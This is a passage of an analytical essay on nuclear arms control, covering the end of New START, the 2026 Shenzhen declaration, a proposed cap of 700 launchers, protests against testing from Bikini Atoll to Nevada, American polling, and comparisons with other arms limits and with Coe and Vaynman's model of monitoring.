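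It is less clear that American defences caused China's expansion. The new silo fields appeared in 2021, well before Golden Dome, and Beijing has barely acknowledged them, let alone explained them. China may also want a larger force for status or for a war over Taiwan. Whatever started them, the two programmes now reinforce each other, since each government can cite the other's programme to justify its own. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese limits.

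### Was it the war in Ukraine?

A simpler explanation of New START's end is that the United States and Russia had become enemies again, and that the complaints about China, Britain, France and missile defence were excuses. Much of the record supports this. Russia stopped admitting inspectors six months after it invaded Ukraine, and later tied the treaty's resumption to an end to American support for Kyiv. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in 2023 that Moscow would no longer discuss arms control separately from its other disputes with Washington. Two days before the treaty expired, he said dialogue would require far-reaching changes in America's overall policy towards Russia. China likewise broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

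Russia's September 2025 offer to keep to the limits for another year also suggests that outside arsenals and missile defences were not decisive for Moscow. Putin made the offer after Golden Dome was announced, without setting any limit on interceptors or asking anything of Britain and France. Russia gave up little by making it, but a government that considered the ceiling unsafe would have been very unlikely to do so.

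The explanation works less well for the United States. Trump asked for China to be included in 2019 and 2020, before the full-scale invasion, and American officials who wanted more warheads in 2024 gave China's arsenal as a main reason. The concern about China was persuasive in Congress and the Pentagon because its arsenal was growing. In 2010, when that arsenal was small and stable, the Senate approved New START without China. Critics see the demand for a three-way treaty as a "poison pill", a condition chosen because the other side is bound to refuse it, and that may have been some officials' motive.

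Hostility also cannot explain why the testing halt outlasted the ceilings on arsenals, because it affected both. Russia acted against both New START and the test ban treaty in 2023. Most plausibly, the war in Ukraine ended inspections and kept the two governments from negotiating a successor to New START, and the growth of China's arsenal was the main reason Washington did not mind losing the numerical limits. Missile defence did its clearest damage earlier, to START II. Its main effect on New START was to give Moscow a grievance and a reason to build weapons that the treaty did not cover.

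### Shenzhen and the pledge of 700

Trump, Xi and Putin made their first joint nuclear statement at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It is one of four points in the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). The leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no ceiling on arsenals and does not mention missile defence or testing.

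The five major nuclear powers had already used the same formula in January 2022, so only the promised dialogue was new. Trump told Reuters on the flight home that a country with 4,000 warheads would find it psychologically difficult to agree to cut them by half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026). Lewis proposes a shared cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which is attractive because a country would find it easier to promise to keep what it has. The table breaks down Lewis's totals by type of weapon. The American and Russian totals are from 2022, and some of the smaller numbers are estimates.

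| | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 | about 208 |
| China, every launcher loaded | 550 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 642 | about 58 |

The three countries are much closer in missiles and bombers than in warheads, so an equal limit is possible. Lewis wants each president to state that his country will keep to 700 as long as the other two do, and to publish a list of the systems that count. Moscow rejected a similar idea in late 2009, when START I was about to expire and the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the treaty's limits. It refused partly because only a ratified treaty could let foreign inspectors in, an objection that would not apply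 to a pledge without inspections. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that China might accept the idea, since it is unlikely to cross 700 even with every launcher full.

The pledge would restrict the United States sooner than the totals suggest. Its 220 submarine missiles would fill eleven boats with 20 tubes each. If the Navy reopened and loaded the four converted tubes on each of those boats, the total would rise by 44 to 703. Refilling the 50 land-based silos that the Air Force keeps empty but usable would instead bring the total to 709. The United States would have to give up part of an option that Congress has already paid to prepare, in exchange for a Chinese promise not to exceed a number that China may not have planned to reach.

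The definitions would cause problems too. New START counted a bomber as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 km or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. China's H-6N probably meets neither test, because it has a shorter range and carries a ballistic missile instead, so China could leave it off the list. The limit would also leave out China's intermediate-range missiles, which can reach American bases and allies in Asia.

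The larger gap is in warheads. If China filled all 550 of its launchers for land-based missiles and put three warheads on each missile, it would have 1,650 on those missiles alone, more than New START allowed either party in total. Lewis accepts that the pledge would not stop China from approaching parity and offers it as a way to gain time for talks. The pledge would not limit Golden Dome, which China and Russia could cite as a reason to stop observing it. Because each country's promise would depend on the other two keeping theirs, all three would be released if one withdrew.

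## Fallout, protest and public opinion as enforcement

A state that tests nuclear weapons can face sanctions from other governments and protests and boycotts from the public. People began protesting in the 1950s, when fallout from open-air tests contaminated their children's food. Limits on arsenals have had popular support too, but governments have seldom faced serious consequences for abandoning one.

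### From Bikini Atoll to baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosive yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion. The blast threw up pulverised coral, and radioactive material from the bomb stuck to the coral as the fireball cooled. The heavier grains came down within hours.

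On March 1, 1954, the US Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over inhabited atolls to the east. People there suffered burns and hair loss, and the US Navy evacuated them about two days later. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Inspectors found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and some 30 million people signed a petition against hydrogen bombs. In April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing.

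Large explosions also lift fine particles into the stratosphere, where they can stay for a year or more and spread around the world before rain brings them down. The substances in fallout that matter most for food are iodine-131 and strontium-90. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but cows that eat contaminated grass quickly pass it into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. US government scientists later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers. Strontium-90 takes 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. It moves from soil to grass to milk, and because the body treats it like calcium, it builds up in growing bones and teeth.

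Scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth to measure how much strontium children had absorbed. A baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year of life, so it records the strontium in the diet at that time. From late 1958 volunteers asked families to send in teeth with details of the child's birth, the mother's address during pregnancy and how she had fed the baby. A single tooth held too little strontium to measure, so the laboratory pooled teeth from children of the same age. By 1970 families had sent about 320,000 teeth.

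The physician Louise Reiss, who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 as children born in 1950. That finding cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty, because those children did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The survey measured exposure, not illness, and US officials maintained that the doses were small compared with natural radiation. But parents had not agreed to any dose, and collecting the teeth made hundreds of thousands of families aware of the exposure.

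### The treaty of 1963

By then opponents of testing were well organised. American activists had founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Negotiations to ban all tests began that year but stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year of suspicious underground events, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three.

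A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided that argument, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders also wanted some kind of agreement. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. President Kennedy then campaigned for it, warning on television of children "with cancer in their bones". By September about four in five Americans supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

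The treaty allowed underground tests of any size, as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders, and it did not limit weapons. The parties promised to seek an end to all tests "for all time", an aim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later repeated, according to Inter Press Service's *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing*. But the American military chiefs had demanded a vigorous underground programme in return for their support, and they got it. The United States carried out 56 tests in 1968, more than in any year before the treaty except 1958 and 1962.

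Moving tests underground removed most of what had alarmed people. There was no mushroom cloud, and strontium-90 levels in baby teeth fell. The St Louis committee behind the tooth survey turned to other kinds of pollution. Underground tests occasionally leaked, as the Baneberry test in Nevada did in December 1970, but a leak upset people downwind for a while and did not affect milk nationwide. The testing states kept testing for almost three decades after the move underground.

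France is separate evidence of this effect because it stayed outside the treaty. It tested in the air over French Polynesia until 1974. Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and New Zealand sent frigates towards the test area. After France announced it would move its tests underground, the court dropped the case. France kept testing underground there for another two decades.

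### Semipalatinsk

In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, leaked radioactive gas. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his poems on live television, read out a protest instead. Thousands of people attended the meeting that followed and founded a movement, which they named Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with American protesters. Over a million people signed its petition. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made such a campaign possible, as Soviet citizens would have risked prison for it ten years earlier.

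According to the movement, the Soviet military cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned for 1989. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk took place that October. The military then turned to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, where it carried out only one test before Gorbachev announced a new moratorium in October 1991. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests there. The United Nations marks that date every year as a day against nuclear tests, The Korea Times reported.

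The closure came eight days after a coup failed in Moscow, when the Soviet republics were breaking away, so protest alone did not cause it. But testing had stopped almost two years earlier, while the Soviet state still controlled the site and its generals wanted to continue. That earlier halt is the best evidence that a public can stop a testing programme.

### The French tests of 1995 and 1996

In June 1995, President Chirac announced a new series of underground tests in Polynesia. Many people remembered that French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer, to keep it from disrupting earlier tests. Shoppers in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and northern Europe boycotted French wine and other goods. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal the day after the first test in September.

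Governments also reacted. New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors, and the South Pacific Forum suspended its dialogue with France. Australia excluded a French company from a military aircraft contract, and France recalled its own ambassador in response. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution deploring the current tests by 85 votes to 18, with 43 abstentions. Several of France's European Union partners voted for the resolution. Chirac had already called off a summit with Italy over the issue.

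New Zealand also tried to reopen its court case against France. The judges refused because their 1974 ruling covered only atmospheric tests, so France's move to underground testing protected it legally as well as politically.

The boycotts hurt particular exporters, such as winemakers, more than the French economy as a whole, and France still got the test data it wanted. But during the protests Chirac accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions. He then ended the series two tests early and, in March 1996, signed the protocols of the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone treaty. The protests probably did more to make this the last French series than to shorten it. They also show that people will protest nuclear tests even when no fallout reaches their milk. Chirac had announced his plans three months ahead, so opponents knew where and roughly when the tests would take place.

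### Nevada and Congress since October 2025

Opponents have had no American nuclear test to organise against since 1992, but President Trump's order to resume testing showed how they might react. KTNV's *Nevada representatives fight against potential nuclear testing* reports that more than 900 nuclear explosions took place at the Nevada site, 100 of them above ground, with clouds visible from downtown Las Vegas. The station interviewed a Las Vegas woman who blamed radiation at the site for the deaths of her parents and grandfather, who had all worked there.

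Within days the Democrats in Nevada's congressional delegation wrote to Trump asking him to reaffirm the moratorium, but they disagreed about legislation. Dina Titus, whose district is in Las Vegas, introduced the RESTRAIN Act to ban explosive tests (Rep. Titus's office, *Rep. Titus Spearheads Effort to Prevent the Resumption of Nuclear Testing*). Her colleagues Susie Lee and Steven Horsford proposed to let a president test if Congress approved, which Titus considered too lenient. The Senate version would also have made the president show that he had consulted the state concerned (Senator Cortez Masto's office, *Cortez Masto, Rosen, Western Senate Colleagues Introduce Legislation*, 2025). All these bills came from Democrats, and Republicans controlled both houses.

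Republicans mostly played the order down. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana thought it reasonable but added that it "doesn't mean we're going to start blowing up nukes outside of Las Vegas" (Salem, 2025, *As STRATCOM nominee testifies, Trump said start testing nukes*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright told people near the old test sites that they had no reason to worry. Even the order's supporters evidently saw little advantage in defending an explosion in Nevada. Some opponents exaggerated the danger. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada said that new tests would contaminate every bit of air, groundwater and soil in the United States, but an underground test pollutes mainly the rock and groundwater around it unless it leaks.

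Titus said the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 contained parts of her bill that would block Trump's plans, though her office's *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* does not specify them. The Washington Times (2025) reported the opposite, that the act would end the moratorium, because it lifts the ban on underground tests if a foreign state tests, as North Korea had done. But that clause repeats the wording of the 1992 law, under which India's tests had already lifted the ban, so the act probably changed little in either direction. Congress also asked for a briefing on how much a full-scale test would cost and how long it would take to prepare.

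Opponents tried again in 2026. *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others* (Salem, 2026) reports that Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, withdrew a testing amendment in committee in June. Later that month Horsford drafted an amendment for the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have required 180 days' notice and the approval of Congress. A response to a foreign test would have required the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate.

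Opposition in Nevada has been less partisan. When some of Trump's former advisers called for a return to testing, local groups formed a coalition organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The coalition's main arguments concerned groundwater and health, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevadans form anti-nuclear testing coalition amid resumption calls*. In a poll of 600 registered voters that the coalition commissioned in August 2024, 73% opposed new explosive tests in the state. The poll predates the order, and an opponent of testing paid for it. But the state legislature also unanimously passed a resolution against testing, according to NTI's *Nevadans Against Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

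### The missile protests and the end of the treaties

Protests against nuclear arsenals have drawn even larger crowds than protests against tests. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and two years later well over a million marched in several countries. Women camped for years outside Greenham Common, the British air base that was to receive some of the missiles.

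In the United States, the freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied for it in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, nine states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in eight of them approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one.

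Neither movement got what it asked for at the time. The missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The INF Treaty came four years later, after Gorbachev had taken power and decided to accept deep cuts. NATO governments claimed that deployment had brought Moscow back to the table, while the protesters credited their own pressure. The protests helped shape the American position. Partly to reassure Europeans, President Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up these missiles entirely, and the treaty adopted that proposal.

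When the INF Treaty ended in 2019, small groups of activists demonstrated, but there were no crowds like those of 1983. When New START expired in February 2026, arms control groups published statements, articles and polls, but again there was no mass protest. In June the House Armed Services Committee voted down a proposal to review US nuclear plans in light of the treaty's expiry.

### What people tell pollsters

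Kull, Gallagher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,264 registered voters for *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, just before the United States gave notice to leave the INF Treaty. Large majorities wanted to keep all three limits, including both treaties. Before answering, respondents read a short briefing on each limit, and for the two treaties they also read arguments for and against.

Later polls used simpler questions. On 30 October 2025, YouGov asked 3,235 adults whether they would support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing "of nuclear weapons" (*Would you support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing*, 2025). According to TASS's *Americans mostly disapprove of Trump's nuclear testing plan*, 46% were opposed, 34% in favour and 19% undecided. YouGov did not specify in the question whether "testing" meant nuclear explosions, so some respondents may have had missile flights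 in mind.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* describes a January 2026 poll about Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for another year. In March, Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) and *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026) gave results for two versions of a question about a larger arsenal. One version mentioned forecasts that China would have over 1,000 warheads by 2030.

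| Survey | Question | For the limit or against more weapons | For ending it or for more weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, early 2019 | Continue the testing moratorium | 87% | 12% |
| Kull and colleagues, early 2019 | Stay in the INF Treaty | 66% | 30% |
| Kull and colleagues, early 2019 | Extend New START | 82% | 18% at most |
| YouGov, October 2025 | Resume testing | 46% | 34% |
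| Nuclear Threat Initiative, January 2026 | Keep New START's limits for another year | 87% | 13% at most |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Expand the arsenal | 39% | 28% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Expand the arsenal, given China's growth | 32% | 40% |

Support for keeping New START's limits was about as high as support for the testing moratorium had been in 2019, so these figures do not show that Americans care more about tests than about the number of weapons. Attitudes to both can also shift. One sentence about China turned a plurality against a larger arsenal into a plurality for one. In 2019, 85% of Republicans approved of continuing the testing moratorium, but after Trump's order 60% supported a return to testing. The wording and the briefing differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but many Republicans probably followed their president.

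Voters can also approve of nuclear limits in a poll without basing their vote on them. In the January poll, 54% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured a deal with Russia on nuclear limits, but 41% of all respondents and 53% of Republicans said it would make no difference. An administration could let New START lapse against the wishes of most of its own voters because few of them would base their vote on the issue.

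### Protest and strategic interest

The timing of these protests fits the claim that a visible event mobilises people better than a number. They followed the Bravo accident, the leak at Semipalatinsk and Chirac's announcement, and they faded when tests moved out of sight. The missile protests fit too, because they concerned particular weapons arriving at bases near people's homes. The expiry of New START brought no such visible change, since the same missiles stayed in the same silos.

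It is harder to show that protest made governments stop, because in each case people who cared little about fallout had their own reasons to agree with the protesters. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had just finished their largest series of tests, could continue testing underground, and hoped that the treaty would hinder newcomers such as China. By 1992 the Cold War was over and Russia had stopped testing. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, like many American experts, opposed new tests because Chinese tests in response would help only China.

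Strategic interest is only part of the explanation. The Soviet generals wanted to continue testing at Semipalatinsk, and President George H. W. Bush disliked the American moratorium of 1992 but signed it because Congress had attached it to a spending bill he wanted. Fallout also gave leaders who wanted a treaty in 1963 an argument that voters understood, and without it Kennedy might not have won 67 votes in the Senate. Protest appears to have decided when and where governments tested, and sometimes whether a government reluctant to stop could continue, but only where some officials already thought they could do without the tests.

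Protest also restrains some governments more than others. The Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history in October 1961 despite protests around the world, because its own citizens could not object. China tested without facing any movement at home comparable to the one in Kazakhstan. Russians and Chinese who opposed a new test today would have little chance to organise, so their governments would mainly have to fear the reaction abroad. An American president would face opposition at home as well. A new American test would probably take place underground about 65 miles from Las Vegas, and the long preparations would give opponents ample warning, as they did in 1995.

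## Do other arms limits show the same pattern?

The contrast between limits on acts and limits on holdings has so far rested mainly on one testing halt and two arsenal treaties. Other arms limits offer a check, including an earlier pause in nuclear testing that ended within three years and a limit on the size of tests that the United States and Russia appear to have broadly kept for fifty years. The pattern roughly holds, but the exceptions suggest that how much a state gives up by obeying a limit matters more than whether the limit covers an act or a stock of weapons.

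The table measures ongoing periods to 20 November 2026. Some observed lives are disputed.

| Limit | Covers | Legal life | Observed life | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing pause, 1958–1961 | Act | None | 2 years 9 months | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| 150-kiloton limit on underground tests | Act | 35 years 11 months, still in force | 50 years 7 months, perhaps with slight breaches | Still in effect |
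| Testing halt | Act | None | 30 years 3 months, with alleged small breaches | Still in effect |
| Informal halt in destroying satellites | Act | None | 21 years 3 months | China destroyed a satellite in 2007 |
| Pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests | Act | None | 4 years 7 months | Still in effect |
| Washington and London naval treaties | Holding | 13 years 4 months | About the same, with some oversized ships | Japan gave notice |
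| SALT II | Holding | None | 7 years 5 months | United States exceeded one limit |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Holding | Almost 31 years for Russia | 15 years that other parties could check | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| INF Treaty | Holding | 31 years 2 months | 26 years at most, on the American account | United States withdrew |
| New START | Holding | 15 years | 8 years for the numerical limits, perhaps longer | Expired |

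### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not test. The United States stopped on 31 October, in the middle of a test series, but Soviet tests continued for a few days at a second site. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer but that it would not resume testing for the time being.

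New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that the Soviet government promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did. The American pledge ran out at the end of that year. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to announce any test beforehand. From then on, the pause had no agreed text or length. It continued after France's first nuclear test in February 1960, even though France was an American ally.

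On the evening of 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. The United States had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels and replied about two hours later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and set off more than fifty further explosions by early November. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet government must have started preparing during the Geneva talks. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

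That month, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union had decided to resume testing partly because its military needs had been building up. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* lists missile defence as probably the most urgent of these. The analysts also believed that Western firmness over Berlin had almost certainly influenced the timing. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. They had some reason to expect this, because Eisenhower and Kennedy were under pressure to end the pause so that the laboratories could test low-yield battlefield weapons (Burr and Montford, 2003).

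This is the most damaging case for the idea that limits on acts last. It shared with today's halt the act it banned, two of the main states and much the same legal form, but the technology was very different. By late 1958 the United States had carried out fewer than 200 tests and the Soviet Union fewer than 100, and both were still developing warheads for their first long-range missiles. Neither had a laboratory substitute good enough to replace testing. The Cold War was also at its height, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference in outcome was due to technology and how much to politics.

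### A test limit that both sides kept before ratifying it

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but in 1976 each side separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *TTBT*.

The limit required both countries to change what they were doing. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976 and at least 13 American ones in roughly the same years. Three of the Soviet tests were 1.5 megatons or more.

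Because the treaty was not in force, the two sides did not exchange the geological data that would have made yields easier to estimate, so it was harder to settle the dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the American accusations on overestimated yields. Since even a bomb's designers cannot predict its yield exactly, the negotiators had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would call for consultations but would not count as violations.

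In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. The evidence fit either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and the committee could see no military purpose for slight breaches. It noted that the Soviet Union relied on proven designs and that tests below 150 kilotons met most of its needs. Hiding a 300-kiloton test in a cavity would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

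Like the warhead limit in New START, this limit was set above zero and led to arguments over small breaches. It survived anyway, probably because neither government would have gained much by breaking it. Disputed evidence seems to do the most harm when the suspected breach is valuable, as it was with Russia's 9M729 missile.

Ratification made no visible difference to the parties' behaviour. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a US report from before the treaty took effect, argued that both countries were already obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose because neither had said it would not ratify. The CTBT's supporters make the same argument today. Neither country has acknowledged a test since 1992, so the past 34 years provide no independent evidence about the limit.

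### Anti-satellite tests

A missile that hits a satellite can leave thousands of fragments in orbit, some of them for decades. The Soviet Union announced in 1983 that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. In September 1985 an American fighter destroyed a satellite with a missile, and Congress then barred further tests of that kind. No treaty banned these tests. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the two powers' restraint as a tacit understanding.

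China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007, ending a halt in anti-satellite tests that it had never agreed to. Thirteen months later the United States shot down a failing satellite, officially to keep its toxic fuel from reaching the ground. India destroyed a satellite in 2019. In November 2021 Russia hit an old Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter.

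On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites. About three dozen other countries have since made the same promise, but most of them have no such missiles. Russia, China and India have not joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call for such pledges. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

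No destructive anti-satellite test is known to have taken place since Russia's in 2021. But eleven years also passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, before any state had pledged to stop, so the past five years are weak evidence that the pledges work. The pledges also restrict little. The United States keeps interceptors that can reach satellites, and it can practise by aiming at an empty point in space. Like the nuclear testing halt, the pledge lets a government keep the weapon and learn about it in other ways.

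### Warships, bombers and tanks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could have. Japan could have three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain. The London treaty of 1930 extended a pause in battleship building to 1936 and also limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies.

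Neither treaty provided for inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows from government records that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers displaced well over the 10,000 tons that the treaties allowed. The limits ended because Japan withdrew legally, not because of these breaches. Its navy resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Tokyo gave the required two years' notice. In 1937 Japan began building a battleship of about 64,000 tons, well above the old treaty maximum of 35,000.

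SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement of June 1979, limited launchers and bombers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. The U.S. Department of Defense records that both sides complied until 1986. This slightly overstates Soviet compliance, because the Soviet Union never dismantled the approximately 250 launchers and bombers that the treaty would have required it to.

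President Reagan had campaigned against SALT II but broadly kept to its limits for more than five years, even after December 1985, when the treaty would have expired had the Senate approved it. In May 1986 he said that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, citing Soviet violations. In November the Air Force put cruise missiles on its 131st bomber, which took the country over the combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and missiles with several warheads. This limit on holdings had lasted seven years without legal force, despite very bad relations, until the United States wanted to deploy a weapon that would exceed it.

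Critics of arms control see such patience as a fault. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, complains that Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. SALT II partly fits this description, as does the INF Treaty between 2014 and 2019. On this view, an agreement's long life may show only that one party was reluctant to respond to violations. The complaint applies less to the testing halt, since most American weapons experts believe the halt favours the United States even if others cheat a little.

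The treaty on conventional forces has the widest gap between law and practice. In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, agreed that neither bloc would keep more than 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. They set similar limits for artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, with data exchanges and inspections to verify compliance. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years.

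One of the two blocs dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect. A 1999 revision replaced the bloc totals with national ones, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia was below its overall ceilings, but it objected to extra limits on forces in its north and south, to NATO's expansion and to American plans for missile defence in Europe. In December 2007 it suspended the treaty and stopped sharing data. It formally left in November 2023, more than a year after invading Ukraine, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

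The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among abandoned agreements that made East-West relations more predictable. Cost alone does not easily explain the treaty's end, because Russia was not close to reaching the ceiling when it left.

### Why states agree to limits at all

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so rarely agree to limit arms when both sides would save money. They argue that monitoring reveals cheating but can also reveal military secrets that the other side could use, so a deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state dangerously vulnerable.

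Some limits need no inspections because each side can watch the other with satellites or spies. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement of this kind a closed deal. In their model it is possible if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, and k is the cost of secretly building weapons. λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for being caught. The factor δ, a little below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes a period later. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

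The faster a state can arm in secret, the more reliably the other side must be able to detect it. Take invented values of S = 10, k = 1 and G = 30, and ignore δ. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least 11% of attempts. If the chance is 30%, it must detect about 71%. Battleships are slow to build, so ordinary spying was enough to monitor limits on them. France and Britain also discussed limits on land and air forces between the wars, but governments could convert airliners and call up reservists quickly. Only inspections would have made such limits credible, and Britain refused them because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

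The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators made inspections less revealing. The United States first proposed access to any site at any time, then realised it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. The treaty instead let inspectors monitor a production plant with a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left, without revealing the design of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman explain why states make agreements, not how long the agreements last. But their distinction suggests that a limit each side can check alone should survive bad relations better than one that needs the other side's cooperation. The SALT II limits held after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Russia ended inspections under New START but continued to respect the treaty's numerical limits, at least approximately. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe depended on data exchanges, and once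 these ended, the other parties could no longer properly verify Russian compliance.

In their model, a limit of zero is not always the easiest to enforce. They also point out that a skilled state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one allowed none, because a few secret weapons matter much less to a state that already has a hundred. A test ban avoids this problem for the major powers because they already have weapons, so one small secret test would not turn any of them into a nuclear power.

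Lamberth and Scharre look at whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want limits on weapons that seem horrible or destabilising but have little military value. Limits are feasible when the rule is clear, states can comply and verify that others do, and few countries need to agree. They find that complete bans have done better in wartime than rules with exceptions. Legal status seems to make little difference. States mostly hold back because they fear others will respond in kind.

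Some of the limits on acts in their examples failed badly. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended within weeks. Before the First World War, governments had agreed not to use projectiles to spread poison gas, but Germany released it from canisters at Ypres in 1915. An army under fire gains far more by breaking a rule than a laboratory gains from one more test in peacetime.

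### Short treaties are often short on purpose

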